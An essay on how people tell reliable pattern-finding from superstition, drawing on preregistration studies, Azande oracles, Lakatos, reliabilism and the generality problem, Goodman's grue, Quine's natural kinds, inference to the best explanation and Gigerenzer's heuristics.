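Many psychologists now recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish or deposit a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect data. Munafò and colleagues call it a form of blinding, because nobody can adapt a plan to results that don't exist yet. In 2015 Simmons and colleagues set up AsPredicted, a website where researchers preregister a study by answering eight questions. Researchers can still explore their data afterwards, but readers can see which analyses they had planned.

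There is some evidence that committing to a plan before seeing the results makes findings more reliable. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials of heart treatments and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome publicly, 17 found a benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two did. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary psychology papers with "registered reports", which a journal agrees to publish based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

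Neither comparison was a randomised experiment. Medicine had changed in other ways by 2000, and a new heart drug now has to beat better existing treatments. Many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers often choose to repeat a study because they doubt it. Still, a success rate of 96% is hard to believe, because studies with 80% power would have succeeded only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis in those papers had been true.

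Critics of preregistration make two main objections. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that psychology's deeper problem is vague theories, and that preregistering a prediction doesn't help if the theory would also have allowed the opposite prediction. This applies Gelman and Loken's complaint about Bem to an earlier stage of research. Other researchers have compared published papers with their preregistered plans and found that authors often depart from the plans without mentioning it, so a plan is a safeguard only if somebody reads it.

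Simmons and colleagues noticed something similar when they looked up how researchers had cited their 2011 paper. In it, they had asked authors to disclose all their measures, groups and exclusions, and to have at least 20 people in each group, a request they came to see as the least important. Of 23 papers in three leading journals that cited these recommendations, only four cited all the disclosure rules. The most common choice was to mention only the 20-person minimum.

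### Spearing the moon

Blondlot and his colleagues could explain every failure by weak eyes or fatigue. The Azande had similar explanations for the failures of their oracles. They blamed witchcraft when a granary fell on people. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), Evans-Pritchard writes that Europeans don't try to explain why it fell on those people in particular. To them, the termites ate the supports, the people were sheltering from the heat, and nothing connects the two.

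The anthropologist Max Gluckman once telephoned a student to say that his dentures had broken, and asked why he should attribute this to chance rather than witchcraft. Evens, in *Witchcraft and selfcraft*, writes that he was still thinking about the question years later. One answer is that we can test an explanation by chance over many cases, though not on a single one. For example, if witches make granaries collapse on people, this should happen more often to people with enemies than to people without, whereas if only termites are responsible, having enemies should make no difference.

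Azande who wanted to know whether someone had bewitched them consulted the poison oracle. They gave poison to a chicken and told the oracle to kill it if the answer was yes. Then they gave poison to a second chicken and told the oracle to spare it if the answer was yes. The verdict counted only if one chicken died and the other lived. This is a strict check, because if the question has no effect on which chickens die, the two tests will contradict each other at least half the time, whatever the poison's death rate.

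They also checked the poison. A man might tell the oracle to kill the chicken if he was going to spear the moon that day. If the chicken died, they concluded that the poison was bad. A chemist similarly tests a new batch of reagent on a sample whose contents she knows.

When an oracle contradicted itself or made a false prediction, the Azande concluded that something had gone wrong on that occasion, such as the use of the wrong poison, a broken taboo or interference by a witch. A healer who failed might be a fraud, but they did not take this as a reason to doubt healers in general. Evans-Pritchard found the Azande perfectly able to reason about all this, but their explanations for failure relied on the same beliefs that the failure might have called into question. He ran his own household by consulting the oracles and thought it as good a method as any other he knew.

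The Azande could weed out bad batches of poison and dishonest healers, but their checks never tested whether poisoning chickens could reveal anything about witches. Testing that would have required asking many questions whose answers were known to others but not to the person giving the poison, which is the method Wood used with the screens.

### Closed and open

The anthropologist Horton, in *African Traditional Thought and Western Science* (1967), argued that the two have more in common than most of his colleagues thought. Spirits in traditional African religions explain events partly as atoms do in physics. A few hidden beings account for many different events, in ways that people couldn't have guessed from the events themselves. On his view, the main difference is that people in traditional cultures aren't aware of alternatives to their basic theories. He called this situation "closed"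 and the situation of scientific cultures "open". Someone who knows only one theory has to explain its failures within it, since giving it up would leave nothing in its place.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu objected that Horton had unfairly compared the everyday beliefs of Africans with the work of Western scientists. He thought Horton should have compared them with everyday beliefs in the West, where many people avoid the number 13 and few can give the evidence for atoms. Keita (2007), in *Horton Revisited*, accepts that some African thought, including practical knowledge, resembles science, but thinks that religion and magic don't.

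Others doubt that traditional thought was ever so closed. When the anthropologist Geschiere reread Evans-Pritchard, he was surprised by how orderly the Azande's system of explanation seemed. More recent studies of witchcraft emphasise uncertainty and disorder, and describe how easily people adapt such beliefs to modern life. Horton himself later gave up the sharp contrast between closed and open thought and put more weight on competition between theories.

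The revised version better fits what happened with N-rays. Blondlot lived in an open society and knew of the alternative explanation, that he was imagining the brightening, but it didn't change his mind. It mattered that physicists elsewhere, who had nothing to lose if N-rays didn't exist, were free to test them and publish the results.

### The planet that wasn't there

Most scientists make excuses for failed predictions, so doing this is not always a sign of superstition. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists normally take their main theory for granted and suspect the equipment or the researcher when a result disagrees with it. In his account, they turn against the theory only after serious failures have accumulated, and abandon it only when they have a replacement.

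In their usual work, scientists are right to keep an established theory when a measurement contradicts it. A student whose measurements contradict the law of gravity has almost certainly made a mistake. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, this time close to the sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan, and several reported seeing it. Munafò and colleagues cite these sightings as a case of people seeing what their theories had led them to expect. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

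The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when it is reasonable to protect a theory. He thought that scientists always shield the core of a theory by changing the assumptions around it. A change is an improvement if it leads to new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. If scientists only ever make changes to explain away the latest failure, the theory is "degenerating". Galle knew where to point his telescope in 1846 because astronomers had assumed that there was an unknown planet. Astronomers made the same kind of assumption about Vulcan, which gave them a place to look, and by looking they eventually found out that it wasn't there. When the Azande supposed that a witch had interfered with the poison, they could check only by asking an oracle.

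Kuhn made a similar point about astrologers in 1970. They admitted that many of their forecasts failed and had sensible explanations, such as not knowing the exact moment of a client's birth. Doctors and weather forecasters gave similar explanations. But an astrologer could do very little with a failed forecast, whereas an astronomer whose prediction failed could take new measurements or correct the calculations.

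Lakatos admitted that no one can use his standard to decide when to give up on a theory, because a degenerating theory may recover. People who argued that the earth moves, despite the evidence of their time, turned out to be right. It was reasonable by this standard for Blondlot to keep looking for N-rays after he retired in 1909 and for other physicists to ignore him.

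## If one habit yields both, can we trust its products?

Lakatos's standard applies to theories that scientists have worked on for years, but most beliefs never get that much attention. The diner who blames the mussels doesn't have them tested. If the same habit leads an athlete to believe in lucky socks, it is fair to ask whether the diner's belief is justified.

Philosophers call a belief justified when a person holds it in the right way. A belief can be true without being justified, as when someone makes a lucky guess. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, tried to explain what the right way is. People regard beliefs from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation as unjustified, and beliefs from eyesight, memory or good reasoning as justified. Goldman's explanation was that wishful thinking and guesswork often go wrong, while eyesight and memory usually get things right.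 He proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, a view now called reliabilism.

On this account, justification comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one in the distance, and a varied sample justifies a conclusion better than a narrow one. A belief can be justified even if its holder can't defend it, so animals and young children can have justified beliefs. A justified belief can also be false, because a reliable process sometimes goes wrong.

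Goldman needed a separate rule for reasoning, because even perfect reasoning from false premises can lead to a false conclusion. He required the premises to be justified too. By this rule, a Zande man who hears from the poison oracle that his neighbour is a witch, and works out who must have made him ill, has an unjustified belief even if he reasons without error. Goldman admitted that people are tempted to call such a man justified, because he did as well as he could with the beliefs he had, but thought this kind of justification had less to do with knowledge.

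Reliabilism judges a belief by its history, but Goldman counted whatever sustains a belief as part of that history. So reliabilism need not contradict Popper's view that origins are irrelevant. Kekulé's belief in the benzene ring may have begun with a daydream, but the chemical evidence that sustained it can still justify it.

### One gardener, three processes

If noticing patterns were a single process with a single rate of success, reliabilism would tell us how far to trust it. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) argued that any belief can be described as the product of many different processes. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. She has used her eyes, which is fairly reliable. She has also recognised a maple by its leaves, which is probably more reliable, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction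 (the window pane), which usually doesn't work. A reliabilist has to say which description counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Suppose a gardener pours cold tea on two tomato plants and both thrive. She suspects the tea helped, so she tries it on ten more, and nine thrive, although normally only half of her plants do. She now believes that cold tea is good for tomatoes. We could describe how she reached this belief as noticing a pattern, as noticing a pattern in a small sample, or as noticing a pattern and testing it.

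Suppose 1,000 gardeners each have a hunch about something to pour on tomatoes, and 100 of the hunches are right. With a treatment that works, 90% of plants thrive. With a useless one, 50% thrive, the same as with no treatment. If each gardener treats two plants, both will thrive for about 81 of the gardeners whose hunches are right and 225 of those whose hunches are wrong. If these gardeners each treat ten more plants, at least nine will thrive for about 60 of the 81 and only two of the 225.

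| What the gardener did | How often this leads to a true belief |
| --- | --- |
| Noticed a pattern | Unknown, but probably more often than not |
| Noticed a pattern in two plants | 26% |
| Noticed a pattern and tested it | 96% |

The first row is so broad that it covers both learning that flames are hot and seeing faces in clouds. All three descriptions fit the gardener, but they lead to very different conclusions about whether to trust her.

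Whether science and superstition come from the same process depends on how we define the process. They do if the process is noticing a pattern, but mostly don't if it also includes testing the pattern. Defenders of the shared-capacity claim and defenders of the filter claim may therefore agree on all the facts but describe them in different amounts of detail.

Reliabilists have tried to find a rule for choosing the right description of a process. Goldman suggested that a process should work on beliefs about any subject. Otherwise "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would count as a process, and a perfectly reliable one if the Pope were infallible. But the diner and the athlete both inferred a cause from a single occasion, and their inferences differ mainly in subject, so this rule would treat them alike. Minds don't seem to ignore the subject, since Garcia and Koelling's rats readily linked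 illness to a flavour but not to a light. A reliabilist could reply that the diner also relied on justified beliefs about seafood, while the athlete had no equivalent beliefs.

Another idea is to describe each process in full causal detail. Conee and Feldman objected with an example. Smith knows what an elm leaf looks like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms, so he counts the notches on the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If no other tree has leaves exactly like this one, Jones's process, described in full detail, never goes wrong, so on this view he is as justified as Smith.

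Broad descriptions fail too. A glance is enough to see a tree in the garden but not to count its leaves, so "glancing" produces both good and bad beliefs. Conee and Feldman also considered leaving the choice of description to psychologists, but objected that a good psychological explanation can be broad or narrow, depending on what it is for. They concluded that the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

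The philosopher Michael Bishop replied that every plausible theory of justification has this problem, so it is no reason to reject reliabilism in particular. Conee disputed his examples in *The specificity of the generality problem* (2013). *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) examines Juan Comesaña's proposed solution, that anyone who can say what a person based a belief on can also say which process matters. This works well for the gardener, because it distinguishes her belief, which rests on twelve plants, from the one she would have held if she had stopped at two. None of the proposals has won general acceptance, but to decide whether to believe the gardener, we mostly need to know what her evidence was.

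### Green emeralds and grue ones

Even a person with plenty of evidence has to decide which pattern it fits. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide it into regions. One point gives one region, two points give two, and three, four and five points give at most 4, 8 and 16. Most people expect 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31. Doubling fits the first five cases but is the wrong rule, as it was when Titius used it for the planets.

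The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that every observation fits more than one pattern. Something counts as "grue" if someone observes it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has seen is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but if the second is true, emeralds that miners first dig up in 2100 will be blue.

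Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of grue, blue if observed before 2100 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2100, and bleen otherwise", so to them green would be the idea whose definition mentions a date.

Further testing doesn't settle the matter either. A geologist who digs up a thousand emeralds tomorrow and finds them all green has confirmed both hypotheses. This is a problem for the filter claim, because a test can only choose between hypotheses that predict different results. There will always be other hypotheses that fit every result so far, and scientists ignore nearly all of them without testing them.

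Goodman thought people are right to prefer ideas that have long been used in predictions, a quality he called entrenchment. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a 1965 article, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. Entrenchment is also a poor way to tell science from superstition. People have long made predictions about the unlucky and those born under Scorpio, whereas "radioactive" was a new word in the 1890s. Goodman could rule out predictions that had already failed, but astrologers usually make forecasts too vague to fail.

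### Creatures that are always wrong

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people and other animals are born with a sense of which things are alike. An animal that has received food for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Like Popper, Quine thought that nobody could learn from experience without some such starting point. He used natural selection to explain why this sense works, since creatures whose predictions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce (quoted in Sankey, *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*).

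Evolution may explain why green seems natural to us and grue does not, but it can't show that green is the right choice. An ancestor who expected leaves to be grue would have done as well as one who expected them to be green, because the two expectations won't differ until 2100. Quine's argument is also circular, since biologists' evidence for evolution depends on the kind of inference he was using evolution to defend. He admitted this but didn't mind, because he thought philosophers have no firmer ground than science from which to judge science.

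Quine didn't think our inborn sense of similarity was accurate. "Color is king in our innate quality space," he wrote, but he thought it mattered little to the workings of the universe. Khalidi's *Naturalizing Kinds* (2013) describes how, on Quine's account, each science replaces this sense with a better one. Chemists compare molecules, for example, and biologists compare ancestry or genes. Biologists first defined vertebrates as animals with a spinal column, and later by descent from a common ancestor, so the group now includes some animals that have no spine. Quine calls the replacement of our inborn sense a development away from the "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012).

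This helps explain Frazer's phrase about the legitimate use of association. A magician who pours water on the ground to bring rain relies on the obvious resemblance between poured water and rain. A chemist also expects similar things to behave similarly, but has learned from earlier chemists that diamond and soot are alike in the way that matters, since both are carbon, and that salt and sugar are not, though they look alike.

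Quine's appeal to evolution also suggests that our habits of inference suit the world we live in. In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), Kornblith lists many reasoning errors that psychologists had found, such as drawing confident conclusions from very small samples. He then quotes a colleague of two of these psychologists, who asked, "If we're so dumb, how come we made it to the moon?" Kornblith answers that the world contains natural kinds, which are stable clusters of properties, and that our minds expect to find them. Sankey gives the example of the platypus. Someone who has seen only a few platypuses, all with webbed feet, can safely conclude that the others have them too, because webbed feet depend on whatever makes an animal a platypus.

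A critic of Kornblith objected that this isn't really inference from a small sample. A person who already knows that members of a species have the same kind of feet can deduce from one platypus what feet the others have. This seems right, and it explains why the diner needed only one bad meal. But the matches an athlete wins in a particular pair of socks have nothing else in common.

Sankey also discusses an objection by Stathis Psillos, who wanted an independent way to tell good inferences from bad ones before accepting that natural kinds make induction reliable. Sankey answers the charge of circularity by saying that induction is reliable because of how the world is, whatever arguments people give for it. That may satisfy a reliabilist, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether "Scorpio" is a natural kind like "platypus".

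### Lovely explanations and likely ones

One way to choose between patterns is to ask which would best explain the evidence. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman named this "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. In a 1991 book of that name, Peter Lipton pointed out that "best" can mean either the likeliest explanation, which is most probably true, or the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". This explanation is likely but not at all lovely. Conspiracy theories are often unlikely but lovely, because a single secret plan would explain many events if it existed.

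Advice to infer the most likely explanation is of little use to people who don't know which one that is. Lipton argued that we use loveliness as a guide to it. The main objection is that we have no obvious reason to think we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds. Lipton named it after Voltaire, who had mocked the idea that we live in the best one. The students who preferred a single disease even when a pair was ten times as likely went wrong by using loveliness as a guide.

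Lipton's main example shows a more trustworthy kind of loveliness. Ignaz Semmelweis worked at a maternity hospital in Vienna with two divisions. In 1844 childbed fever killed 8.2% of the mothers in the first and 2.3% of those in the second. Some people thought a priest was frightening the women to death, because he walked through the first division with an attendant ringing a bell whenever someone was dying. Semmelweis persuaded him to take another route without the bell, but just as many women died.

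A colleague of Semmelweis died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis realised that medical students went straight from autopsies to the first maternity division, while midwives, who did no autopsies, worked in the second. He made the students wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 about 1.3% of the mothers died in each division. His explanation was good because it accounted for the earlier difference between the divisions. Bad air over all of Vienna could explain why women died, but not why more of them died in one division. Explanations that account for differences are more likely to be true because they have been checked against cases where the supposed cause was missing.

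### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a more general objection in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Even people who compare explanations well can only compare the ones they have thought of, and all of these may be false. A detective who gives his three suspects a 20%, 10% and 5% chance of guilt knows who the best suspect is, but that person is still probably innocent.

Good scientists have had this problem. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, compared the known sources of heat and concluded that the sun had almost certainly not lit the earth for as long as 500 million years. It has actually done so for about 4,600 million years, because it runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had thought of in 1862. Thomson did allow that there might be a source still unknown.

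Lipton replied that scientists can judge explanations well only if their background theories are mostly true. Since they arrived at those theories in the same way, he argued, they must be able to come up with true explanations as well as rank them. But Thomson ranked the known sources of heat sensibly, using physics that was mostly true, and the right source was still missing from his list.

Another reply is to add "none of these" to the list. This makes the list complete, but someone then has to guess how likely it is that the true explanation is one nobody has thought of. The guess isn't always wild, since astronomers who have spent a century ruling out alternatives can give "none of these" a lower probability than Thomson could. Some defenders of inference to the best explanation also require the best explanation to be good enough, so the detective, for example, should keep looking.

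Van Fraassen holds that scientists need only believe what a theory implies about things people can observe. Psillos and others have objected that this doesn't avoid the problem, because a theory nobody has thought of might also be more accurate about observable things.

Whether a set of candidate explanations is poor depends partly on who has contributed to it. In the societies that Horton called closed, people could blame any of several witches but had no alternative to witchcraft as an explanation. A rival theory is useful even if false, because it makes people look for evidence that would decide between it and the accepted one.

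### Does a bad origin discredit a belief?

Sigmund Freud argued in 1927 that people believe in God because they wish for a protective father, though he accepted that this didn't make the belief false. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which aims to show that people have no good reason for a belief, even if it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. The belief is true, but someone who learns that it came from a pill should stop relying on it until they have looked it up.

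Goldman describes a similar case in which Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are false. They have made this up, and his memories are accurate. But Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, so Goldman thinks he is no longer justified in believing what he remembers. Evidence that a source is unreliable can undermine a belief even when the source is reliable.

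A debunker of religion might argue that people tend to detect agents who aren't there, that this tendency gave them their gods, and that belief in gods is therefore unjustified. The second step is weak, because most experiments have found no link between false detections and religious belief. Even if that step were right, the argument would face the generality problem again. Detecting agents in general is very reliable, because most of the people we see are really there, but detecting them in fog is less reliable. Nobody can know how reliable it is to detect invisible agents without first knowing whether any exist.

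Debunkers can avoid this difficulty by claiming only that a particular experience is not evidence for a belief. If frightened people would sense a presence in a dark wood whether or not it contained a spirit, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the experience should not change their belief in spirits. They may have other reasons for that belief.

The same kind of argument can be made against science. Kepler's love of harmony led him to false musical intervals as well as his third law. If coming from an error-prone faculty were enough to discredit an idea, nobody should believe the law. We can believe it because it has support that doesn't depend on Kepler's taste. For example, it also fits Jupiter's moons, which he hadn't used to find it. Scientists use fallible eyes and brains for their tests too, but different people using different methods are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident.

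Some defenders of religious belief have used this comparison. William Alston argued in *Perceiving God* (1991) that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on the senses, so it is unfair to demand independent proof that religious experience is. Alvin Plantinga argued in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that if God exists, he has probably given people a faculty for sensing him, in which case their belief in him would be reliable. On this view, a critic can't show that the belief is unjustified without first showing that it is false. Justin Barrett, a Christian who proposed the agency detection device, has asked whether he should stop believing that his wife loves him if scientists explain why he believes it.

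Barrett presumably has other evidence about his wife. Alston is right that we can't check our senses entirely from outside, but we can check one against another, and Wood could check what Blondlot saw by removing the prism. Religious experience is harder to check this way, because people tend to meet the beings they have learned to expect. If the same faculty leads people in different places to believe in incompatible gods, it must often be wrong. Believers can reply that it is right about something less specific, such as that a higher power exists. To support this, they would need a reason to think people agree because such a power exists, not because human minds share a bias.

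### What a rule of thumb is good for

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to calling a way of thinking good or bad in itself. He argues that a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information, is rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. He calls this ecological rationality.

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. In Chicago, 62% of the students correctly chose San Diego. All of the German students did, although they knew much less about American cities. Many of them had never heard of San Antonio and guessed that the city they recognised was larger. This is a good rule because people tend to hear more about big cities. Suppose the rule is right 80% of the time when someone recognises only one of two cities, and people who recognise both are right 60% of the time. Someone who recognises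 half of a list of 100 cities, and guesses when both names are unfamiliar, will then get about 68% of all possible pairs right, compared with 60% for someone who recognises every city. But the rule fails for places famous for other reasons, such as Chernobyl.

Pattern-seeking can be judged in the same way. Wilke and Barrett's participants guessed as though fruit came in clumps, which is sensible in a wood but useless at roulette. Blaming an illness on the last unusual meal works well for food poisoning but badly for typhoid, whose symptoms usually take more than a week to appear. Goldman had considered the extreme case of a world where a kindly demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He wasn't sure whether wishful thinkers there would be justified. On Gigerenzer's view, their rule would be rational in that world but irrational in ours.

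Gigerenzer's view has its own generality problem, because an environment can be as large as the earth or as small as one card table. It also measures a rule's success by what the rule achieves, which need not be true belief. In Foster and Kokko's example, an animal does best to run from a sound that comes with a predator 12% of the time. Running is rational in Gigerenzer's sense, but if the animal also believed each time that a predator was there, a reliabilist would call that belief unjustified.

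People can also change the environment to suit the rule. If the gardener tossed a coin to decide whether each tomato plant got tea or water, she could trust what she saw when she compared the two groups, provided she had enough plants. She would still be noticing a pattern, but sunny spots and good soil would no longer be likely to create one.
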